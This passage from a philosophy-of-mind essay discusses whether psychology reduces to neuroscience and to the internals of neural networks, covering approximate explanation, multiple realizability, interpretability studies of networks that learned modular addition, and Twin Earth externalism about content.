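| Eliminativist (connectionist theories survive) | No scientific value | Exactly correct for all of cognition |
| Limitivist | Approximately correct | Exactly correct for all of cognition |
| Revisionist | Exactly correct, once revised | Exactly correct for part of cognition |
| Implementationalist | Exactly correct | Exactly correct, but irrelevant to how the mind is organised |

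These differences would affect research. Suppose psychologists have a symbolic program that models how we understand sentences. An implementationalist would try to build the program's basic operations out of units and leave the program unchanged. A revisionist might replace its memory with a network and keep the rest. Smolensky would ask which features of human performance the program captures and which it misses, then look for a network that produces both.

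### How a lower theory sets the limits of a higher one

Smolensky defends his position with a "principle of approximate explanation". He holds that if the lower theory implies that the laws of the higher theory hold approximately in certain circumstances, we are entitled to use the higher theory to explain what happens in those circumstances. He adds that we will have no other explanation for most of what happens there, because deriving it from the lower theory would be too hard.

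His comparison is with Newton's mechanics, which is strictly false if quantum mechanics is true. In quantum mechanics, an object does not have both an exact position and an exact velocity. For an object of mass m, the uncertainties in the two obey

Δx × Δv ≥ ħ/(2m),

where ħ is about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If a 100-gram ball has a position that is definite to a millionth of a metre, its velocity is uncertain by at least 5 × 10⁻²⁸ metres per second, which nobody could ever detect. For an electron confined to an atom about 10⁻¹⁰ metres across, the figure is nearly 600 kilometres per second. Quantum mechanics therefore explains why Newton's laws work for balls and why they fail for electrons.

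Smolensky expects the rules of symbolic psychology to be exact only for an ideal network with unlimited units, unlimited time and stored memories that do not overlap. Real networks would depart from the rules, and we could use the lower-level theory to calculate by how much. He applies the same idea to David Touretzky's example of a thermostat whose switch bounces briefly as it closes. The bounce makes it slightly false that the heating is on whenever the room is too cold. An engineer could calculate from the physics of the switch how long this rule fails after each change, and show that it fails altogether if the temperature swings too fast for the switch to settle.

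This is nearly the reverse of Fodor's claim that lower-level explanation fails when it reaches the central systems. For Smolensky, the lower-level account covers all of cognition, and the higher-level account fails in conditions that only the lower level can specify. We still need psychology, but mainly because the exact lower-level account is too complicated to use.

In a commentary on Smolensky, Robert Van Gulick questioned whether exactness should matter so much. The laws describing a gas are less exact than those governing its molecules, but they may be more useful for explanation, especially if they hold despite large differences in the molecules. Smolensky replied that we should ask both where the useful generalisations are and where the exact ones are.

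### Explanatory pluralism

McCauley's explanatory pluralism also keeps both theories, without giving the lower-level one priority. He thinks that scientists working at neighbouring levels usually continue to correct each other's work while keeping their own theories and methods.

One of his examples is NETtalk, a network that Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained to turn English text into speech sounds. It takes in seven characters at a time and gives the sound of the middle one. After 50,000 training trials it got about 95 per cent of the sounds right. Sejnowski and Rosenberg tested whether it learned anything like a person by looking for the spacing effect, which psychologists had known about for a century.

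They taught the network 20 nonsense strings of letters, each paired with a random string of sounds, in two rounds of practice separated by 0 to 40 ordinary English words. As in people, recall was better after a long delay (64 words) if the rounds had been far apart, and better after only a few words if the rounds had been close together.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg called their explanation of the effect a different type of explanation from the psychologists'. They discussed how the psychologists' explanations might map onto theirs, and did not claim to have replaced them. They also wrote that modellers may need a more detailed account of the brain's circuits where NETtalk behaves differently from people. Psychological findings can therefore show that a lower-level model is wrong, and they make a fair test because psychologists collected them without that model in mind.

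Bickle and Theurer attribute the spacing effect to a protein and an enzyme. These molecules may well explain the effect in animals, but they can't explain why NETtalk, a network that has neither, shows it too.

Much of McCauley's evidence concerns how to do good research. A reductionist can accept that neuroscientists need an independent psychology for now and still expect a complete reduction in the end. McCauley's warning that a very tight reduction would discourage new ideas in psychology is a reason not to want one too early, but it doesn't show that one is impossible. Hochstein argues more directly against complete reduction. He thinks that the two sciences rely on incompatible simplifications because they represent different aspects of behaviour, so merging their theories would remove what makes each useful. He still thinks that researchers in each science should pay attention to the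 other, because findings in one restrict which theories are plausible in the other.

### Psychological explanations as sketches of mechanisms

Piccinini and Carl Craver deny that psychology has its own kind of explanation. Psychologists often explain an ability by dividing it into simpler ones, which philosophers call functional analysis. In 2011 Piccinini and Craver argued that a functional analysis is a sketch of a mechanism that leaves out some of the mechanism's structure. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, Piccinini concludes that psychology describes aspects of the same mechanisms as neuroscience. On this view, a psychological explanation can be true, but it is incomplete until researchers fill in the missing parts and turn the sketch into a full mechanistic explanation.

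*Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) tests this on an experiment by Saul Sternberg, who showed people a short list of digits and then asked whether a test digit had been on it. Each extra digit on the list added about 38 milliseconds to their response time. If people compared the test digit with each item in turn and stopped when they found a match, a four-digit list would require four comparisons when the test digit was absent and an average of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/4 = 2.5 when it was present. "Yes" answers should then be about 57 milliseconds faster, and the gap should grow with longer lists. Sternberg found no such gap and concluded that people check the whole list before they answer.

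This seems to explain the result without mentioning any part of the brain. Rumana thinks Piccinini and Craver are right only about explanations of individual acts. A full explanation of one person's answer on one occasion would include everything that made a difference to it, including her neurons. In Rumana's view, their argument fails for explanations of a general type of behaviour and for narrower questions, such as why "yes" answers are no faster than "no" answers. Rumana adds that a functional analysis depends on the task. In Sternberg's experiment, the right answer depends on which digits were on the list. If tasks are independent of the mechanisms that perform them, functional analysis includes something that a description of the mechanism leaves out.

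Other critics defend psychological explanations as they stand. *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2020) argues that some cognitive models meet the standards for good explanation even though they do not describe mechanisms. According to *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question*, Piccinini and Craver use reasons about what functional analyses ought to be to support a claim about what they are. Psychologists may have good reason to want the parts a functional analysis leaves out, but the analysis could still explain something without them.

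Piccinini also makes a stronger claim, quoted by Weiskopf, that an analysis must be wrong if no structures in the system carry out its steps. This is reasonable if it means that something in the brain must do the comparing in Sternberg's task, but requiring a separate place for each step is too strict, since the same areas can take part in several processes. Even on the weaker reading, discoveries about the brain could refute Sternberg's account, so psychology can have its own explanations that do not mention the brain and still have to answer to evidence from neuroscience.

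### Whether the middle position collapses into elimination

In *From connectionism to eliminativism*, Stich argues that Smolensky's position is more radical than Smolensky admits. If exact laws exist only at the level of units, symbolic theories are false, as Newton's mechanics is. Stich knows that the falsity of these theories is not enough for elimination, so he asks whether anything in a network could be the symbols they describe.

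Stich concludes that symbols are like caloric, a fluid that physicists stopped believing in although its theory had a long and productive history. In a symbolic model, a person who stops believing that the hippie touched the debutante adds a sign for "not" to a separate string of symbols. When researchers retrain a network to answer "no" to the same question, they change weights throughout the network, and usually no identifiable group of units represents the proposition both before and after retraining.

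Smolensky replies that Stich has drawn the wrong lesson from caloric. Scientists abandoned the fluid but kept the large-scale theory of heat, which the theory of molecular motion explained and refined. When scientists explain a higher theory by a lower one, things that had seemed solid often turn out to be patterns in something else, and he expects this to happen to symbols.

The history supports both of them. In the 1820s Sadi Carnot, who still thought of heat as caloric, showed that the greatest possible efficiency of a heat engine depends only on the temperatures between which it works. Physicists gave up caloric and kept the result, which they now write as

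maximum efficiency = 1 − T₂/T₁,

where T₁ is the temperature of the hot side and T₂ that of the cold side, both in kelvins. An engine working between 500 K and 300 K can turn at most 40 per cent of the heat it takes in into work. So a higher theory's laws can survive even if the things it described do not exist. Smolensky's principle protects the laws, while Stich's argument is about the things.

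Some philosophers have since defended moderate eliminative connectionism. They hold that symbolic theories are false, that symbols do not exist, and that higher-level theories without symbols will gradually replace symbolic ones. They also argue that the principle of approximate explanation gives symbolic theories no special advantage. This seems correct, because under the principle we can use any higher-level theory that approximates the lower-level one well, which need not be the one we have now.

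Having only approximate laws is not a good enough reason to eliminate something, though. Smolensky expects connectionist theories to approximate neural ones, so that standard would eliminate his units too. Andrew Woodfield and Adam Morton, also commenting on Smolensky, compared symbols to contracts. A person can enter into a contract by signing her name, and the contract is real even though all she did was move a pen. Smolensky objected that a contract has effects only because people recognise signatures and act on them, and he could not see what would recognise symbols inside a network.

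The middle position is therefore stable as a view about explanation, because people can keep explaining behaviour with a theory that holds approximately, in conditions they understand. The position leaves open whether the things the theory describes exist, which depends on whether something in the system does what the theory says they do.

### What the limits mean for explaining a system by its internals

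If Fodor was right about domains, researchers should find it easier to explain a network's early visual processing than its reasoning. They could still record every step of the reasoning, but the record might be too complicated for them to learn much from it. Explanations can also be limited in coverage. A researcher who has traced how a network adds two numbers has explained that ability, but she has to start again to explain how it translates a sentence.

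Marr's point applies to the toy umbrella network, whose weights do not show that its purpose is to keep people dry. If Davidson was right, no strict law would let us infer a system's reasons from its weights either.

Limits of accuracy are more encouraging, because they give researchers something definite to look for. A user of the toy network might notice that it recommends an umbrella whenever the forecast chance of rain is above 0.5. This rule is useful, and researchers can work out from the weights exactly when it holds. It holds whenever the darkness of the sky is at least 0.2. But when the sky is completely clear (darkness 0), a forecast of 0.6 gives A an activity of 0.48 and B an activity of 0.24. The final unit then receives 2 × 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.72, which is below its threshold of 1, so the network does not recommend an umbrella. Under a clear sky, it recommends one only if the forecast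 is at least about 0.83.

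## Does the same ability always rest on the same mechanism?

A researcher might work out from a network's weights when it will recommend an umbrella, but this explains only that network. Another network might give the same advice with different weights, and two people who both expect rain might do so with different patterns of neural firing. This possibility, called multiple realizability, has been the best-known reason since about 1970 for thinking that psychology cannot reduce to neuroscience.

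### The argument in three premises

Hilary Putnam defended the unity of science with Paul Oppenheim in 1958, but in *The nature of mental states*, first published in 1967 (Putnam, 1975), he argued that pain is not a brain state. If it were, he reasoned, every creature in pain, whether a reptile, an octopus or an extraterrestrial, would have to be in the same physical and chemical state, and no creature incapable of pain could be in that state.

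Putnam thought it possible for a psychological state to have the same physical basis in different species, since octopuses and mammals evolved very similar eyes from different kinds of cells. But the theory he was attacking requires this of every psychological state. It is false if octopuses and mammals share even one, such as hunger, that rests on different physical states in each, and he thought such a case overwhelmingly probable.

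The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* sets out the resulting argument against reduction:

1. Types of mental state are multiply realizable.
2. If they are multiply realizable, they are not identical to types of physical state.
3. If they are not identical to types of physical state, psychology does not reduce to a physical theory.

The second premise follows from what identity is. A mass of one kilogram is the same thing as a mass of about 2.2 pounds, so nothing can have one without the other. If one person is in pain when her C-fibres fire, and another is in pain when some other fibres fire and her C-fibres do not, then pain is not the same thing as C-fibre firing.

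The third premise assumes that reduction needs identities, not just reliable correlations. Lawrence Sklar supported this with the Wiedemann–Franz law, which links how well a metal conducts heat to how well it conducts electricity. Physicists can use it to deduce laws about one from laws about the other, but nobody thinks the theory of electrical conduction reduces to the theory of heat conduction. The correlation suggests that both depend on the metal's microscopic parts.

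Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, defined by how it responds to sensory input and how likely it is to lead to other states and to behaviour. He argued that similar behaviour in two animals is some reason to think they are organised alike, but a much weaker reason to think they are physically alike. He admitted that animals in the same state resemble each other partly because of how we identify the state. For example, we would not call an animal thirsty unless it tried to drink and stopped when it had drunk enough.

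### Fodor's special sciences

Fodor extended the argument from states to laws. He called every science other than basic physics a special science, and his example of a special-science law was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. A bridge law for "payment" would have to cover all the varied payments people have made and any others they could make, and he saw no chance of finding one. He thought psychology was in the same position, especially since computers might one day satisfy its laws without neurons.

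The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives an example from Zenon Pylyshyn. An American pedestrian sees a car crash, takes out a phone and dials 9, then 1. We can predict that he will dial another 1, because we know what he saw, what he knows about emergency numbers and what he wants. People can learn the number in many ways and press the keys with different movements. A physiological account of one caller would describe one way of learning and dialling the number, and Pylyshyn argued that it would miss the generalisation that covers all of them.

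A reductionist could try to cover them all by listing the alternatives. Suppose psychology has the law that anyone in state P goes into state Q, and that each state has two neural forms. Then we can argue as follows:

- If N₁ then M₁, and if N₂ then M₂.
- A person is in P exactly when she is in N₁ or N₂.
- A person is in Q exactly when she is in M₁ or M₂.
- Therefore, if P then Q.

The argument is valid. Fodor objects that a statement about "N₁ or N₂" isn't a law, because neuroscience has no category that includes both and nothing else. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, replies that the derivation still explains much of why the psychological law holds. He adds that familiar laws also cover many alternatives. For example, water at a given pressure boils at 101 °C, at 102 °C and so on, but we have a short way of saying so.

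Water boils by the same process at each of these temperatures, while N₁ and N₂ may work quite differently. Sober accepts this but doesn't see why it stops the derivation from being an explanation. He seems right when the list of possible forms is short, but the list doesn't explain why such different states have matching effects. Natural selection might explain this, since it favours whatever mechanism gets an animal to water, but that explanation is not in the neural laws. If the list never ends, nobody can write the bridge law. Sober points out that the obstacle would then be the endlessness of the list, not the mere fact that there is more than one form.

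### The square peg and the round hole

Putnam also argued that a lower-level account can be complete and still explain badly. Suppose a board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole with one-inch sides. A cubical peg with 15/16-inch sides goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the diagonal of its face is 15/16 × √2, or about 1.33 inches. If the peg and the board are rigid, this explains the result. A physicist might deduce the same result from the positions and forces of every particle in the wood, but Putnam held that this deduction would be a terrible explanation, or not one at all, because it hides the shape and the rigidity in irrelevant detail.

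Sober answers that telling people more than they want to know is different from failing to explain. If someone said that the peg doesn't fit because it is green, that would be a failure, since the colour has no effect on the outcome. The particles do have an effect. Moreover, micro-level detail can be exactly what we need. Suppose that smoke always contains one of two harmful ingredients, that the first gives a smoker a 20 per cent chance of cancer and the second a 10 per cent chance, and that 70 per cent of smokers inhale the first. The chance for smokers in general is then

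0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17.

The 17 per cent figure is correct for smokers as a group but wrong for every smoker whose ingredient we know. An oncologist would want to know about the ingredients even though cancer from smoking is multiply realizable in this example.

The question being asked often determines whether the broad explanation or the detailed one is better, so Sober goes too far in concluding that the choice is a matter of taste. A list of the particles in the wooden peg won't tell us whether an aluminium peg of the same size would fit; for that we need the geometry. But if we ask why this peg snapped when a similar one didn't, we may need to know about the wood.

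Putnam also argued that the laws of a capitalist economy depend on conditions that are accidental from the standpoint of physics, so nobody could deduce them from physics alone. Lugg points out in *Putnam on reductionism* that the pressure of a gas also depends on its container, which is just as accidental from the standpoint of molecular theory. If that dependence doesn't stop thermodynamics from reducing to mechanics, a similar dependence doesn't stop economics or psychology from being reduced either.

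### One reduction for each kind of creature

Kim's local reductions are one reply to this argument. Each of their bridge laws covers only creatures with a certain structure. If a creature has structure S, it is in mental state M exactly when it is in physical state P. David Lewis had made a similar suggestion in 1969. "The winning lottery number is 03" and "the winning lottery number is 61" can both be true if they are about different weeks. Similarly, pain can be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs.

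Physicists accept that temperature can be reduced to physical mechanisms, even though those mechanisms differ from one system to another. In a gas, temperature is the average kinetic energy of the molecules. In a solid, it relates to how they vibrate in a lattice. In a plasma, the molecules have broken apart, and even a vacuum, which contains no molecules, can have a temperature.

Kim's difficulty is deciding how narrowly to restrict each reduction. People's brains differ, and one person's brain changes as she learns or recovers from an injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Terence Horgan thought that a mental state might have very different neural forms even in one person at a single moment. A reduction that held for only one person at one time would hardly count as science.

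John Bickle replied that even in a single gas, countless arrangements of molecules give the same temperature. Two molecules with energies of 1 and 5 units have the same average energy as two molecules with 3 units each. Temperature can still be reduced to the average energy of the molecules, so the example is a good answer to the claim that variety alone prevents reduction. But this reduction succeeds because all the arrangements share a simple quantity, the average energy. Whether a psychological state can be reduced in the same way depends on finding something comparable that the different brain mechanisms behind it share.

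Kim and Lawrence Shapiro concluded that the premise meant to protect psychology, that different mechanisms can produce the same ability, could instead break it up. Shapiro observed that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one are not different ways of being a corkscrew, because the metal makes no difference to how they pull corks. If two devices do work differently, there may be little to say about both except that they remove corks, and he called such shared laws "numbingly dull". Kim argued that a scientific category should group things by what they can cause, so if human pain and octopus pain have different causal powers, "pain" is really two categories.

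Some shared laws are informative, though. For example, NETtalk and people both show the spacing effect, which nobody could have predicted just from knowing that both can learn.

### Brain maps and the choice of grain

Others doubt that the same mental state takes different neural forms. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that if it did, neuroscientists' methods of mapping the brain would not work. Korbinian Brodmann, who published the best-known map of the cortex in 1909, compared 55 species from 11 orders of mammals and gave matching areas the same numbers. He drew his borders by looking at cells, but he wanted to understand what each area does. Later researchers distinguished 32 visual areas in macaque monkeys, partly by how the areas connect and how they lay out the visual field, and assumed that much of the result would hold for humans. Brain-imaging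 studies average over many people, and the averages would be useless if each person's brain worked differently.

Bechtel and Mundale think the same mental state seems to rest on different brain mechanisms because philosophers describe mental states in less detail than brains. They describe hunger so broadly that octopuses and humans share it, but describe brains so finely that any difference counts. Described in more detail, the two hungers also differ in what the animals look for and how they look for it. Similarly, we could tie the belief that it will rain to any behaviour that avoids getting wet, or only to reaching for an umbrella.

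This is a fair criticism of Putnam's octopus, but the evidence from brain maps is weaker than it looks. *Testing Multiple Realizability* (listed as *Testing Multiple Readability*) discusses their argument and objects that it concerns homologous structures, which animals share because they inherited them from a common ancestor. Monkeys and humans should therefore see in similar ways whether or not other ways are possible. The relevant test is whether an ability that evolved more than once rests on the same mechanism each time.

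Experimenters can also look for a second mechanism by rewiring an animal. In ferrets, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Mriganka Sur redirected the nerves from the eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The ferrets could still see using that part, but less well than normal ferrets. Shapiro takes this as a warning about such examples, because the rewired ferrets differed from normal ones in their ability as well as in their brains.

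### Two networks with the same outputs

A small example can show what "same ability" and "different mechanism" mean. A staircase light has a switch at the bottom and another at the top, and it is on when exactly one switch is up. The variable x is 1 if the lower switch is up and 0 if it is down, and y is defined the same way for the upper switch. Each unit in the two networks below fires, with a value of 1, if its condition holds, and has a value of 0 otherwise.

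- Network A: h1 fires if x + y ≥ 1, h2 fires if x + y ≥ 2, and the output fires if h1 − h2 ≥ 1.
- Network B: h1 fires if x − y ≥ 1, h2 fires if y − x ≥ 1, and the output fires if h1 + h2 ≥ 1.

| x, y | A: h1, h2 | B: h1, h2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network A in effect counts the switches that are up and checks for at least one but not two. Network B checks separately for x up alone and for y up alone. A's hidden units don't show which switch is up when only one is, and B's don't distinguish both up from both down, so relabelling the units can't turn one network into the other.

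Besides producing the same outputs, A and B both recode the inputs before the last step. Any network of threshold units that computes this function has to do so, because a single unit connected directly to x and y could not compute it. Such a unit fires when w₁x + w₂y ≥ t, for some weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold t. To stay off when both inputs are 0, it needs t > 0. To fire for either input alone, it needs w₁ ≥ t and w₂ ≥ t. But then w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2t, which is more than t, so it also fires when both inputs are 1. This explains why both networks recode their inputs, and the explanation comes from the task and the type of unit, not from either set of weights.

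Silencing h2 reveals the difference between the two networks. A then fires whenever at least one switch is up, while B fires only when x is up and y is down. The networks also disagree on inputs outside the original four. For x = 2 and y = 0, both of A's hidden units fire and its output is 0, but B's output is 1. So whether they have the same ability depends on which inputs we count. This supports Bechtel and Mundale's point about grain, but the networks still work differently on the original four inputs, where their outputs agree.

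### Twenty million versions of a stomach circuit

A small circuit that drives stomach muscles in crabs and lobsters is better biological evidence than the octopus. Three groups of its neurons fire repeatedly in a fixed order. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) built a computer model with one cell for each group. They used five or six versions of each cell and five or six strengths for each of seven connections, and simulated all 20,250,000 combinations.

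Roughly a fifth of the models fired in the right order. About 450,000, or 2.2 per cent of all the models, also matched the timing recorded in lobsters. Some of these had almost indistinguishable rhythms even though their cells and connections differed widely. The circuit therefore doesn't need one precise setting, though nearly 98 per cent of the settings failed to produce both the right order and the right timing.

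Simulations show only what is possible, but measurements show that real crabs vary too. In 2006 David Schulz, Jean-Marc Goaillard and Eve Marder measured currents in the same identifiable neuron in different crabs, and found that some were two to four times as large in one animal as in another. Lamont Tang and colleagues later warmed the circuits of different crabs. Up to about 23 °C the circuits kept much the same rhythm, but at higher temperatures the timing varied more between animals, and eventually the rhythm broke down. As with networks A and B, differences between the circuits had little visible effect until conditions moved outside the ordinary range.

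A reductionist can say that all these circuits have one mechanism with different settings, since they have the same cells, the same connections and the same kinds of ion channel. That seems the natural description, but the settings don't combine as neatly as molecular energies do. Jorge Golowasch and colleagues showed this in 2002 with a model of a single neuron. They collected many settings that made it fire one spike in each burst, averaged them, and got a neuron that fired three. A bridge law for "one-spike burster" might exist, but it would have to describe an oddly shaped region of possible settings, which a computer could find but a simple average could not describe.

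### Networks that learned to add

In the crab, the wiring is the same and the settings vary, but trained networks may differ in the procedure itself. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that a common reason for looking inside networks is the idea that one task has many possible algorithms. As evidence, they cite *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) by Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and others, who trained small networks on clock arithmetic, in which 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Their clock had 59 hours, but twelve are enough to show the two methods.

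Both methods place each number on a circle, so that 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The Clock method adds the angles. It uses multiplication to do so, through the formula

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b,

and gets 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The Pizza method instead finds the point halfway between the two numbers. That point lies at 210°, half of 420°, so doubling its angle gives the same answer. But its distance from the centre is only 0.5, and for two numbers on opposite sides, such as 9 and 3, the halfway point is the centre itself and has no direction. A network using the Pizza method therefore needs several circles, on which the numbers are spaced differently, so that a pair that is opposite on one is not opposite on another.

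Networks trained on the same examples could learn either method, depending on small differences in their design or random starting weights, and some used more than one method side by side. The Pizza method gives a weaker signal for some pairs of numbers, so researchers could tell the methods apart by how strongly a network's output favored the right answer, even when all the answers were correct.

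Later work disputed this apparent example of two algorithms for one ability. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that the two solutions are versions of a single, more abstract procedure, which sorts numbers into several overlapping groups and combines the groups to identify the answer. Gabriela Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then concluded that the internal representations of the two network designs have equivalent shapes. The networks may therefore share an algorithm at one level of detail and not at another. Researchers can settle this disagreement in detail, unlike the one about octopus hunger, because they have every weight in the networks.

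### Whether large networks converge

Language models are much larger than these networks, and the evidence about them is mixed. Rishi Jha, Collin Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks assign to whole texts. They trained a translator to turn one network's embeddings into another's without showing it the same text in both forms. For some pairs of networks, the translated embeddings came close to the real ones, with a similarity of up to 0.92, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. That would be impossible if each network arranged texts in its own arbitrary way.

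Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2025) compared a Transformer, which accesses earlier words directly, with Mamba, which carries forward a running summary of the text. They used sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a long learned list. Most features in one model had a close counterpart in the other. Both models also had a similar circuit for continuing a repeated sequence, although Mamba stored information about each word one position later.

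Two other studies make such results harder to interpret. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same part of a single model, Llama 3 8B, changing only their random starting values. Two lists of about 131,000 features each had only 30 per cent of their features in common. Since the tool can give different lists for the same network, different lists for two networks may be weak evidence that the networks themselves differ. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić found that common measures of similarity can rise just because networks are larger, which makes the networks look more alike than they are. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but networks still tended to place the same items close together.

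Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues (2025) found that networks can draw the same picture using different internal mechanisms. They started with networks that each draw a single picture, such as a skull. These networks had evolved on a website where people repeatedly picked the images they liked. The researchers then trained other networks in the usual way to draw the same pictures. Changing one weight in the evolved skull network could open or close the mouth, while changes in the trained one tended to distort the whole picture.

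Together, these results suggest that networks trained on similar material often represent similar things in similar arrangements. They don't show that networks trained differently must do the same, and two networks could arrange texts or features alike but use that arrangement through different steps. Language models also learn from much the same human writing, so their similarities may come as much from that writing as from any single best way of representing the world.

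### What this does to reduction

These examples count most strongly against the version of reduction that identifies each psychological ability with one detailed physical state in every possible system. The crab circuit makes that identification implausible even within a species, and networks A and B show that it can fail in a system with five units. The examples also count against Nagel's model if its bridge laws must be short and general, like the one for temperature.

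Local reduction is still possible, because each of the two small networks has its own complete explanation. Mechanistic explanation is also still possible, because it never required every system to have the same parts. A reductionist can also look for a common description at a level between the whole ability and the individual weights, as McCracken and colleagues did for addition. If such descriptions are found regularly, multiple realizability becomes a much weaker objection to neuroscience, provided that neuroscience includes describing what circuits compute, not just what cells are made of.

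The evidence gives limited explanation some support, since a generalisation about everyone who can do a task may have no equally simple counterpart in the neural details. But it also raises a problem for psychology, because if two systems share an ability and little else, a psychologist who studies one may learn almost nothing about the other. Similarly, Colin Klein noted that engineers' discoveries about brittle steel mostly do not carry over to brittle glass.

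Applying an explanation of one artificial network to another carries the same risk. The size of the risk depends partly on where the networks came from. If engineers train an existing model a little further, the new model inherits its weights, much as humans and monkeys inherited their visual areas, so it is reasonable to expect the old mechanism to be there. Two networks trained separately from random weights are more like the octopus and the mammal. An explanation that follows from the task itself, such as the need for a hidden layer in the staircase example, will apply to any network built from the same kind of unit. An explanation that depends on particular weights is only a hypothesis about the next network, which can be tested by repeating the intervention there. Someone who had studied only network A might expect the light to be on when h2 is silenced and both switches are up. In network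 B the light would stay off, and it would also stop responding to the upper switch alone.

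## Do a system's internals settle what its states are about?

Either of the two staircase networks could do a different job with the same weights. If an engineer connects network A to two voting buttons instead of two switches, its output shows whether two judges disagree. Someone who knew all the weights could predict every activation in both devices, but couldn't tell from them whether h1 represents that at least one switch is up or that at least one judge has voted yes.

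Knowing all the causes inside a system may therefore not settle what its states are about. This matters because psychological explanations depend on content. The woman takes her umbrella because her belief is about rain, and the umbrella rule links that belief to her desire through what each is about. If internals don't settle content, a neuroscience limited to what happens inside the skull will miss something these explanations use, even if it can predict every movement she makes.

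### Twin Earth and the arthritis patient

In 1975 Putnam gave the best-known argument that content depends on a system's surroundings. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) retell it for AI researchers in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*. Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps has a different chemical structure, XYZ. Imagine a woman on Earth before anyone knew the chemistry of water, and her double on Twin Earth. They have the same experiences and would describe the liquid in the same way, yet the woman's word "water" refers to H₂O and her double's refers to XYZ. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that "water" already referred to H₂O before chemists analysed the liquid, because the chemists discovered what water was rather than giving the word a new meaning.

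What a person's words refer to sometimes depends on other people. Many speakers can't tell an elm from a beech and believe much the same things about both. If one of them points to an elm and says "That's a beech", what she says is still false, because her word refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

These examples concern words, but in 1979 Tyler Burge extended the argument to thoughts. He imagined a man who has had arthritis for years and comes to think that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that arthritis affects only joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same internal history, in a community where people also use "arthritis" for ailments like the one in his thigh. There his words express a true thought, so he cannot be expressing the false thought that he has arthritis in his thigh. His beliefs therefore differ between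 the two communities even though his internal history is the same.

The first man takes the doctor's correction as news about his illness, which suggests that he was thinking about arthritis all along. This answers a critic who could say that he only had a false belief about a word. Physicalists can accept Burge's conclusion because the difference between the two men's beliefs comes entirely from a physical difference outside them, in how other people talk.

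### A content that the doubles share

Fodor objected in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that such differences in surroundings do not affect what people do. Both doubles walk to the tap when they are thirsty. He concluded that psychology needs a narrow content, which depends only on what is inside the head and is therefore the same for both. He described narrow content as a rule that assigns an ordinary content to each setting. For the state that both women express with the word "water", the rule assigns H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth.

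It is hard to say what this shared content is, because any word we use for it refers to something in our own surroundings. Fodor himself later decided that psychology did not need it.

Whether narrow content is enough depends on what we want to explain. It seems enough to explain why the woman's arm moves towards the tap. But to explain why she keeps finding water when she looks for it, we have to mention how her thoughts are connected with water, and this connection extends beyond her head. Similarly, in the umbrella case, we can explain the arm movement without mentioning rain, but not why her expectations are usually right.

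### Content as a position in a space

Paul Churchland's state-space semantics also explains content by what is inside the system. An activation vector is a point in a space with one axis for each unit, and Churchland held that what the point represents depends on where it lies relative to other points. His account is a functional-role theory, which holds that a state gets its content from its relations to other states.

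His best-known example is colour. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the space has one axis for activity in each of three pathways, which match Hering's red–green, yellow–blue and black–white pairs. Orange light produces low activity in the first two pathways and middling activity in the third, while pink produces low, middling and high activity. On a scale from 0 to 1, orange might be (0.2, 0.2, 0.5) and pink (0.2, 0.5, 0.9). The distance between them is then

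√(0² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

Every colour people can see has a place in the space, and nearby colours look alike. If a peach-coloured patch produces (0.2, 0.3, 0.6), it is about 0.14 from orange and 0.36 from pink, so it should look more like orange. Churchland treated tastes similarly, with four axes, and thought that the space for faces probably has at least twenty.

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) continued a dispute with Churchland that they had begun in 1992. Their main objection is that the geometry of a space doesn't determine that its axes measure colour. If the three axes measured sweetness, saltiness and sourness instead, all the distances would stay the same, but the point (0.2, 0.2, 0.5) would represent a taste. One could locate each axis in a further space, but the same question would arise about that space's axes.

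Churchland can answer that these cells represent colour because light in the eye drives them. Fodor and Lepore don't object to this, but they ask why causes should fix the content of only the axes. If red things give the redness axis its content, dogs could give the concept of a dog its content directly, and its position in the space would not be needed to determine that content. This is a serious challenge, though Churchland could reply that outside causes fix the content of a few points and the geometry fixes the rest.

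They also doubt that similar contents could replace identical ones in psychological explanation. The umbrella rule applies only when the same proposition appears in both the belief and the desire. Someone who wants a diamond and believes that a certain shop sells imitation diamonds has no reason to go there, however closely the imitations resemble real diamonds.

Comparing people raises a further difficulty. Suppose one person thinks that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and another has never heard of Guadalajara. The first person's space has an axis that the second person's lacks, and Fodor and Lepore point out that Churchland's geometry does not define similarity between points in spaces with different axes.

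### Comparing networks by their distances

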